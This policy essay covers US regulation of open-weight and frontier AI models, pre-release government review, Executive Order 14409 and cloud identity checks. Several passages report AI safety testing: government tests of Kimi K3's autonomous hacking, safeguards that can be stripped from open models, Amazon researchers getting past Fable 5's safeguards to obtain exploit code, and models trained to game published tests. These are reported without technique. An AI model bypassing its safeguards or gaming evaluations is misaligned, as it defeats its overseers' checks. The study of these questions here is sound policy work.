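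Some organisations have to keep their data on their own machines. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions logs and vulnerability reports that can't easily leave a company's internal systems, and hospitals have the same problem with patient records. A private copy of an open-weight model also keeps working if the developer's hosted version goes offline. In the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

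Not all of these users need the newest models. A hospital that summarises records can probably manage with last year's, and so can many researchers, but a startup may lose customers if its model is six months behind a competitor's. A rule that restricted only the most capable open models would barely affect some of these groups.

### From monitoring to talk of a ban

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly, the US Commerce Department published its main study of open-weight models, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The study came from NTIA, the department's telecommunications and information agency. Its chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options. The government could restrict the release of weights, monitor open models and prepare to respond to specific dangers, or accept and promote openness. NTIA recommended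 monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

NTIA looked at marginal risk, which Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes as the risk specific to open weights rather than the general risk of AI. NTIA admitted that the evidence was thin and wrote, "Quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). It also said that it could offer little insight into future models, so its advice was not a finding that open weights would stay safe.

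By 2025 the concern had shifted to China. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered four measures that year:

- adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- a security advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
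- rules against Chinese open models under the government's powers over supply chains

Colleagues who wanted light regulation stopped all four. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A month later the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Talk of a ban resumed, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

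The cost to small companies would depend on which measure the government chose. The hosting order would fall first on cloud companies, which might decide that a cheap Chinese model wasn't worth the liability and drop it. A startup with its own machines could keep using it. The Entity List might have less effect than either side expects. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has been on it since January 2025, yet its GLM-5.2 model spread faster in 2026 than any other model tracked by the web-hosting company Vercel, according to Huxiu.

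### The July 2026 letter

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on July 24, 2026, was signed by 25 companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, a16z, Y Combinator, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. It argues that open weights widen access, give users more control, and keep prices down through competition. It concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss. The letter asks for computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions".

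An incident that month supported the argument about defenders. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's models. This is only one case, and Hugging Face has unusual expertise in such models, but it shows that defenders can benefit from them.

Many signatories also had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips whenever another model becomes popular. DoorDash, which signed later, was one of three companies that the House committees questioned about their use of Chinese models. The letter names universities among the beneficiaries of open weights, but the longer list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes no universities. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) noted that the letter never mentions China, even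 though Chinese models were the ones officials wanted to restrict.

OpenAI had signed the letter by July 25, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google and SpaceX added their names that weekend. Signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit any company to publishing its own best models. Three weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

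In a post published by Anthropic on July 27, Dario Amodei explained why his company had not signed. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, which it could do whether or not it published the weights. His second fear was misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about either, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

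Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomed proposals to exempt the less capable models of startups and universities. He declined to sign the letter because he doubted its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology wide access would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while even a very fast vaccine programme takes years to protect everyone.

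Critics saw a business strategy in Anthropic's position on open-weight models. David Sacks wrote that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source", and the investor Bill Gurley said that open weights compete with its "corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web. But a ban on Chinese models would have helped Anthropic most directly, and Amodei argued against one. The suspicion is more plausible for mandatory testing. A closed model can pass a safety test with the help of monitoring and filters that can't be kept in place once a model is published, so the same test would block more open models than closed ones. Open models do carry more risk without those safeguards, but their developers have reason to see such a test as a partial restriction on them.

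### What the government did next

In August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The following month the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models through distillation, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported.

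Congress began with the government's own purchases, and Zhou (2026) describes two proposals in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. As of mid-October, Zhou found no Entity List action over distillation and no general ban on commercial use. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips on November 16. That rule targets the training of Chinese models and does not restrict Americans' use of existing ones.

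The coalition behind the July letter had mostly got what it wanted by the autumn. The main exception is startups that sell to the government. A startup whose product runs on Kimi could lose every federal customer under the FIREWALL Act, and it might also stop using Kimi in the product it sells to private customers because it can't afford to maintain two versions.

### What open models can do

Two years after NTIA's study, government testers have much better evidence about how well open-weight models can hack. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February (CAISI, 2026).

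UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in web-browser software into working attacks. Another test measured how far they got through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and The Decoder is the source for GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits.

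| Model | Weights | Flaws turned into full exploits, out of 41 | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0 | 17 |
| Leading American models | Closed | 20 on average | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was much less capable than the leading models, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that, once given access to a network, it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do without them. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

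The gap between open and closed models looked comfortably wide in July because closed models had improved unusually fast that spring, but it soon narrowed. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. The House report cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers have an interest in alarming Congress about Chinese competitors, but the government's standards agency also called the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

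Criminals have begun to use open-weight models. In late September and early October an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A skilled attacker might have broken in with other tools, so the attack does not prove that open weights were necessary.

There is less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models, but this doesn't establish that its answers would help anyone make a weapon. Its safeguards resisted manipulative prompts better than those of other Chinese open models, though CAISI noted that someone running a private copy can get around them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because an attacker then has to teach the model that material rather than just remove its safeguards.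 This might work for virology but is less promising for hacking, because a model that writes good software has already learned most of what hacking requires. Amodei also mentioned work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people could already do without it. A simple version is

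added harm = (H₁ − H₀) × T,

where H₁ is the expected harm per month if the model is public, H₀ is the expected harm per month if it isn't, and T is the number of months until someone else would have published an equally capable model. Suppose a release would raise expected losses from cyberattacks from $100 million a month to $150 million. If an equivalent model would have appeared a month later anyway, the release adds $50 million of harm. If the next one was a year away, it adds $600 million. Where a model helps defenders more than attackers, H₁ is below H₀ and the release reduces harm.

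Both sides can use this idea because it doesn't specify what to compare a model with. Opponents of restrictions usually compare a new open model with the open models attackers already have, which makes the difference look small. Supporters compare it with a world where the best hacking models stay closed and monitored, which makes the difference look large. The first comparison suits a decision about one release but is misleading for a lasting law, because ten successive releases can each add little to the one before and still add a great deal together.

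If an American law holds back an American model and a Chinese lab publishes its equal a month later, the law prevents one month of added harm. It also delays the benefits by only a month, which people who favour open models tend to leave out. A startup denied the American model can use the Chinese one a month later, so the restriction does it little harm. A ban on using Chinese models would be different, because law-abiding users would lose the model for good while attackers kept it. Amodei's objection to such a ban is therefore convincing even to someone who shares all his fears about open weights.

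### Duties that end when control ends

A drafter can separate the duties a developer can perform only while it controls the model from those it can perform without control. Requiring a developer to monitor for abuse or shut a model down makes sense only for copies it runs, and SB 1047's shutdown clause was eventually limited to those copies. If such duties end when the weights are published, researchers don't have to worry that a company will be required to disable their copies. The public loses almost no protection, because the company couldn't have monitored or shut down those copies anyway.

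A company might still publish its weights to escape its duties. To prevent this, a bill can require the demanding work before publication, including an assessment of the model that assumes someone will remove its safeguards. It can also define reasonable care by what the developer knew on the day of release. A company that tested carefully would then not be liable years later for a misuse nobody had foreseen, though the victims might have no one to sue.

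### When a modifier becomes the responsible developer

SB 1047 and SB 53 both use compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes over the duties. This test covers a company that trains a borrowed model much further, but it can't catch people who strip out safeguards, because that can take very little compute. At the chip prices used earlier, $5,000 buys about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than one eight-thousandth of SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning. A startup that teaches a model to answer customers' questions might use the same amount.

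A bill therefore needs a separate rule based on what the modifier does. It could prohibit anyone from knowingly removing a covered model's safeguards against mass harm and distributing the result, regardless of how much the modification cost. "Knowingly" matters because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, and the distribution condition would let researchers break safeguards to study them. Such a rule would deter companies and hobbyists who publish under their own names, but it would do very little about an anonymous uploader abroad or a criminal who keeps the altered model to himself.

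The Senate's defence bill defines a derivative by the model it came from. As Zhou describes it, Section 1651 covers models that are "substantially derived" from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines). A two-person company that shrinks a DeepSeek model to fit on a laptop would be offering a restricted derivative even if the model behaved exactly as before. One reason to be this strict is that a hidden flaw could survive modification, and the House committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

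An ancestry rule burdens companies with tracing where their models came from. The committees themselves say that a company can rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin, so a small supplier may not know what is inside a component it bought. A drafter could let suppliers rely on a written statement from whoever sold them the component, though this would miss some false statements. Ancestry rules also allow any dangerous model whose origin is acceptable.

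### Testing and staged access

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, including Chinese open ones, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. For open weights, a useful test has to include an attempt to train the safeguards away, because the public will have access to the model without them. If only the most capable models need testing, nearly all startups and universities avoid the direct cost, but they still lose access to any model that fails.

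Testing leaves two large gaps. A Chinese lab can ignore the American test and publish its model anyway, and then the rule binds only users who obey the law. A model that passes may become more dangerous later, when someone builds better tools around it, and nobody can recall the published model. A law that forbids publication after a failed test might also face a court challenge if judges treat weights as protected speech.

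Staged access, which delays the public release of a model's weights, is a milder restriction. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, then published them under a licence that lets anyone use them. A two-week delay does almost no harm to a startup, but it also gives defenders very little time, since a bank can easily take longer than that to install a single update across its systems. A six-month delay would give defenders close to the head start that UK AISI measured, but a startup with a year's cash would spend half of it waiting for the model. Drafters could apply the longer delay only to models that can build complete exploits and allow the rest to be released immediately.

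Small defenders are the easiest group to overlook in a staged release. If the early partners are all large security companies, a town hospital gets the model on the same day as the attackers. Reserving some early access for universities and public bodies helps, although the weights could leak from each extra partner.

### University exemptions and public computing

New York's exemption for universities does little to protect researchers, because the main risk to them is that companies will stop publishing weights, and no exemption from developers' duties can prevent that. An exemption from a ban on using certain models would help them more. The FIREWALL Act has a limited one for security research, which a drafter could extend to academic study of how models work. Universities would then hold weights that other institutions can't, and some universities would secure them poorly.

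Public computing can compensate researchers without weakening the safety rule. SB 53 revived CalCompute, the cluster proposed in SB 1047, but only as a plan that still needed funding. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million would buy 25 million chip-hours. Divided among 500 research groups, that is 50,000 chip-hours each, or about six chips running all year. A group could use that to study many open models, but it couldn't come close to training a replacement for a frontier model that its developer kept closed.

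For those closed models, a public cluster could hold the weights. Researchers would send their experiments to the cluster, inspect and alter the model's internal activity there, and take away only their results. Developers would have to agree to this or be required to by law. Startups would gain nothing, because they need to sell products built on the model. The cluster would also be an obvious target for theft, and if a thief published a closed model's weights, nobody could recall those copies either.

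## Licensing and government review before release

Some safety advocates want the government to check the most capable models before release. A licence is the most demanding way to do that.

### How a licence would work

A licence for frontier models would probably involve four steps.

1. A developer whose model meets the law's definition applies to an agency and hands over its safety framework and test results. Some versions require this before training as well.
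2. The agency tests the model, or pays someone else to, and compares the results with a standard.
3. The agency grants the licence, grants it with conditions (such as filters on questions about viruses) or refuses.
4. After release, the agency can suspend or revoke the licence if the developer breaks the conditions or someone discovers a new danger.

Three weaker instruments look similar, apart from what happens if officials do nothing.

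| Instrument | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an agency about the model | The release goes ahead |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may offer early access | The release goes ahead |
| Power to stop one release | Nothing, until officials act | The release goes ahead |
| Licence | Obtain approval | The developer waits |

Licensing every model can cause more delay than letting officials stop individual releases. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year. A licence that takes two months delays all of them, for a total of 40 months. If officials can only stop individual releases, and they hold back one model a year for six months, the total is six months. But they have to learn about the danger in time, and they may miss another dangerous model that a licensing test would have caught.

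### The 2023 proposals

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI models above a certain capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also said new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects.

The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. An independent body would license "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents.

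A licence requirement for every model as capable as GPT-4, the example given, would by now cover a great many startups. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, matching GPT-4 three years later takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost roughly $130,000 at the chip prices used earlier.

Critics objected that requiring approval before release favours firms that can afford to wait. Suppose an established lab and a newcomer each spend $20 million a month during a three-month review, or $60 million in total. A lab with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $2.5 billion from its existing models in that time, while the newcomer earns nothing and has to raise the money from investors who don't know whether the agency will approve its model. Exempting small companies doesn't solve this, because a newcomer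 that could challenge the leading labs probably has to train a large model.

Stigler's theory predicts that established labs will welcome such a rule. But in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Attitudes to AI in Washington had changed by then, and he may have been adapting to them, but his reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI saw licensing as dependable protection from competitors.

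Hawley and Blumenthal also moved to a slightly milder proposal. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have required developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, but it did not require a good result for release.

### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, KQ2 reported. The company gave it to a small group of organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Mythos found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

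Until then, the administration had largely left AI developers alone. In early May its testing centre, CAISI, announced voluntary agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentioned reports that officials were also considering pre-clearance of new models.

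The White House then drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to watch the president sign it. Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous site, says the draft included a 90-day window for government review. Citing the Council on Foreign Relations, it says the White House withdrew the draft for fear of losing ground to China. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, says Trump rejected the draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributes the delay to worries about regulation. These accounts are compatible, since a long review would burden American companies but not Chinese ones.

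Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. BGR calls it a scaled-back version of the draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. Both descriptions make sense if the main change was to the review window, which fell to 30 days. The large firm in the earlier example stood to lose up to $83 million in sales a month, so it would avoid losing up to $166 million per release under the shorter window. The government would have a third of the time to find a problem.

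Under the order, the National Security Agency and others develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability, which determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days. The order prohibits using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A public launch could therefore come even later. The order left the definition of a covered model to a framework due by August 1 and provided no new money. The research service also warned that developers might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to identify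 the risks.

Companies had argued that mandatory testing would slow American innovation, help Chinese competitors and set a precedent for government gatekeeping, according to The Next Web. Making the review voluntary addressed these objections in principle, but it put the burden on the companies that cooperate. A company that submits its model uses staff time, answers questions about its architecture and training data, and may launch a month later than a competitor that opts out.

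### The Fable 5 action

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its newest Mythos-class model with much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were enough for such a model.

Amazon's researchers got around those safeguards by prompting Fable 5 in a particular way. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for AI testing. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the less restricted version for Glasswing partners.

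The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. American programmers therefore lost access under a rule aimed at foreigners, an unusually clear case of a policy burdening people it didn't target.

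On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The episode lasted 19 days.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department ended the controls by dropping a licence requirement in return for security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to share information about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and to set aside computing power for government testing. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so some of the burden still fell on programmers after the controls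 ended.

Anthropic disputes that the danger was new. It says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also says that CAISI's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but other researchers could check the claim about weaker models by running the same prompts. If that claim is right, the model added almost no risk and the controls prevented very little.

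The case for acting is that officials didn't know this on June 12. They had a report from a credible company about a three-day-old model whose predecessor had been too dangerous to release, and they could not tell in an afternoon whether the bypass was narrow or would open up the model's full hacking ability. Stopping first and checking afterwards is reasonable when the possible harm is large, but it is harder to explain why checking took more than two weeks.

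In the same fortnight, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Axios reported that the administration gave it the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for voluntary review by the August 1 deadline and called companies to a meeting about it on August 4 (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The press has reported some of the framework's scope, including that it excludes open models after release. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models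 break free, White House works with firms*).

The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covers, or whether a company that takes part may also share its model with a foreign government. If sharing is not allowed, the British institute that tested Kimi K3 alongside CAISI could lose early access to American models without anyone announcing it.

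Officials have also disagreed about who should do the testing. Some favour the National Security Agency, while others think only CAISI has the right staff, according to KEYT. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

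Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to listen to CAISI, and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on what happened. A developer can therefore pass the government's best technical tests and still not know whether it can safely launch.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, thinks the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer and that OpenAI understood it that way. Officials' own language supports its case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to webindia123's *US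 lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The administration can argue that it dealt with one urgent security problem and otherwise left companies free to choose whether to take part. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the controls ended quickly. While they were in force, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible". A White House official later told CNN that the president's team was trying to "balance innovation and security".

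Legally, the administration is mostly right. OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The restriction on Anthropic was a licence requirement, but it applied to two named models after their release and did not cover other companies' models.

In practice, a developer will ask the government before launching a product if it expects to lose the product otherwise. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the controls, other labs learned that the government may follow a refused request with an order. They face much the same wait as under a licence, but have no application form or standard to meet.

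Still, "licensing system" is a strong term for what happened to two companies in one summer. The claim that such a system exists would look weaker if a lab released a highly capable model without consulting the government and faced no consequences, and much stronger if officials shut down the product of a second company that had declined a review.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. It objects to officials using such a power in secret and without court review, partly because they could use it to punish political enemies.

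### Did avoiding a licence lead to something less predictable?

KQ2 reported that, with no oversight system in place, the administration "responded with a cudgel". A licensing statute would probably have specified who examines a reported jailbreak, how serious it has to be to require action and how long the developer has to fix it. Congress never passed one, so officials used existing export controls, which Congress designed mainly for goods and technology crossing a border.

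A licence probably would not have prevented this, because officials could still have used export controls on a licensed model. The draft withdrawn in May was an executive order, so signing it would not have created a statutory licence. The June order is also a poor test of the voluntary approach, because the Fable action came ten days after it and seven weeks before the framework was due.

Average delay is a bad measure of the difference between review systems, because unpredictable delays most hurt companies that can't spread the risk. Suppose one system always takes 60 days, while another clears nine models in ten immediately and delays the tenth by 300 days, for an average of 30. A large lab with several models might well prefer the second system. A startup that is waiting to build on one of those models and has 200 days of cash would always survive the first system, but would have a one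 in ten chance of going out of business under the second.

An investigator could test the claim by collecting the planned and actual release dates of each frontier model released since 2024, along with its results in government tests. If the present system is predictable, models with similar results should wait about equally long. If the gap between planned and actual dates has grown since June 2026 for reasons unrelated to the results, that would support the critics. The two known cases, of 19 and 12 days, are far too few to test the claim.

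Officials' messages from the days before June 12 would help even more. They might show that someone wanted a narrower power and couldn't find one, or that officials preferred export controls because they were fast and needed no explanation. Most of this evidence is private, but congressional committees can demand it. If another country adopts a statutory procedure, researchers could eventually compare the two, although the governments would also differ in other ways.

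### Design choices and who pays for them

**A review deadline** would let the developer release a model if the agency hasn't decided within, say, 30 days. Without a deadline, a slow review hurts the developer a great deal and the agency hardly at all. A deadline shifts the burden of a slow review to the public, which may get a model that nobody has finished checking. It also helps startups, because they can plan a product around a known date.

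Deadlines only work if the agency has enough staff. The federal testing centre has about 30 people and less than $15 million a year, according to KEYT. If ten developers submitted models in the same month, it would have three people for each, including its managers. Officials who can't finish in time may refuse by default or pause the deadline by asking for more documents, so the law should limit how often they can pause it. A fee of $1 million on each of 15 releases a year would double the centre's budget. Each fee would be under 1 percent of the $139 million it costs to train a model at 10^26 FLOP, and developers would pay it instead of taxpayers.

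If an agency publishes its licensing criteria, a developer can test against them early and avoid building something it can't sell. The agency has to write the criteria and keep them up to date. The public bears a risk, because a developer may train its model to do well on a published test without making it safer. An agency can reduce that risk by publishing the level of danger it won't accept while keeping the test questions secret. The June order's classified benchmarks protect the questions, but a developer without security clearance has to guess at the standard.

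Anthropic's proposal for rating jailbreaks shows what a published standard might contain. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. If officials had used such a scale in June and confirmed Anthropic's tests, Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first measure. They might then have asked for a repair within a week and left the model running.

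The government can review a model while the developer is still testing it. If the developer needs six weeks and the government needs four, testing at the same time takes six weeks instead of ten, so customers get the model a month sooner. But the developer has to let officials see an unfinished model, and the government has to repeat some tests if the safeguards change before launch. Early access also puts more secrets in federal systems, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a possible target for attackers. For a small developer, the staff needed to support two sets of testers may cost more than the earlier release is worth.

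Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance, the government would license private auditors instead of licensing models. These auditors would set standards and certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. Taxpayers would pay less and the government would no longer decide on each release, but developers would pay the auditors, and people harmed by a certified model might lose the right to sue. The main weakness is that developers would choose their own auditors, so auditors could compete by being lenient. The government could assign auditors instead, or revoke the licence of one that missed something serious, but it would then need enough experts of its own to notice such failures.

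**Appeal.** Developers need a way to challenge decisions they think are mistaken. The Center for American Progress recommends that any restriction on a model come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whichever legal power officials use. Covering every legal power matters most for a drafter, because if a statute provides an appeal only against its own licensing decisions, officials can avoid that appeal by using export controls instead.

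Appeals help only if they are fast, because if a court takes a year to rule, often nobody will want the model any more. A statute could let officials restrict a model immediately, require them to justify the restriction to a judge within 14 days, and end it after 30 days unless the judge extends it. A mistaken restriction could then harm the developer and its customers for two weeks before the government had to show that the danger was real. Some of the government's evidence would be secret, so the judge might have to hear it without the developer present. Small developers would still find this process hard to use, because lawyers who can argue a national-security case on two weeks' notice are expensive.

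## Privacy, free speech and government discretion

Civil-liberties groups worry mostly about privacy, as when a cloud provider keeps a copy of a journalist's passport because of a safety rule. A startup exemption or a review deadline can lower what the rule costs companies, but neither protects the journalist. These groups also worry about people's freedom to publish, and about officials who could use a vague rule against a company they dislike.

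### Checking who rents computing power

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was partly a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could trace them. Officials also wanted to know when someone abroad rented enough computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

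Each cloud company would have had to collect every customer's name, postal and email addresses, phone number, payment details and the internet addresses they connected from. It would also have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it, and keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. If a foreign customer trained a model that met the department's definition, the company would have had to report the training run and the customer's details.

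The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, supported the aim but thought the reports would break the law. Its *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) cites the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. A department can't override a statute by regulation. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* raised the same conflict and warned of harm to civil-society groups around the world.

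Americans would also have lost some privacy, because a cloud company can't identify its foreign customers without checking who is American. A driver's licence doesn't prove that someone is American, since foreign visitors can get one. CDT expected companies to ask for passports or green cards and to keep copies in case of an audit. It wanted the rule to make companies destroy those copies promptly, collect less data on foreigners and keep that data for less time.

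The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks ineffective and costly, especially for small businesses. The Chamber represents companies that would have paid for the checks, but its doubt about their effectiveness is reasonable, since a hacker who pays with a stolen credit card can probably get a stolen identity document too. Trade associations including SIIA (2024) suggested considering the AI reports separately from the identity checks.

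That suggestion deserved more attention than it got, because the two aims require very different amounts of data. A hacker needs only one cheap server, so catching hackers means checking almost everyone. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at the chip prices used earlier. If cloud companies checked only customers who spent more than $1 million a year, someone would need about 140 accounts to hide a training run of that size, and nearly all ordinary customers would go unchecked.

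Other repairs also give up some detection or speed:

| Repair | What customers gain | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy identity documents after checking them | Thieves find less to steal | The chance to re-examine a forgery |
| Keep records for six months instead of two years | Less exposure to leaks | The trail of any attack discovered later |
| Report a training run without a name, and require a court order for the name | Officials can't browse customer records | Days or weeks, and the name itself if the judge refuses |
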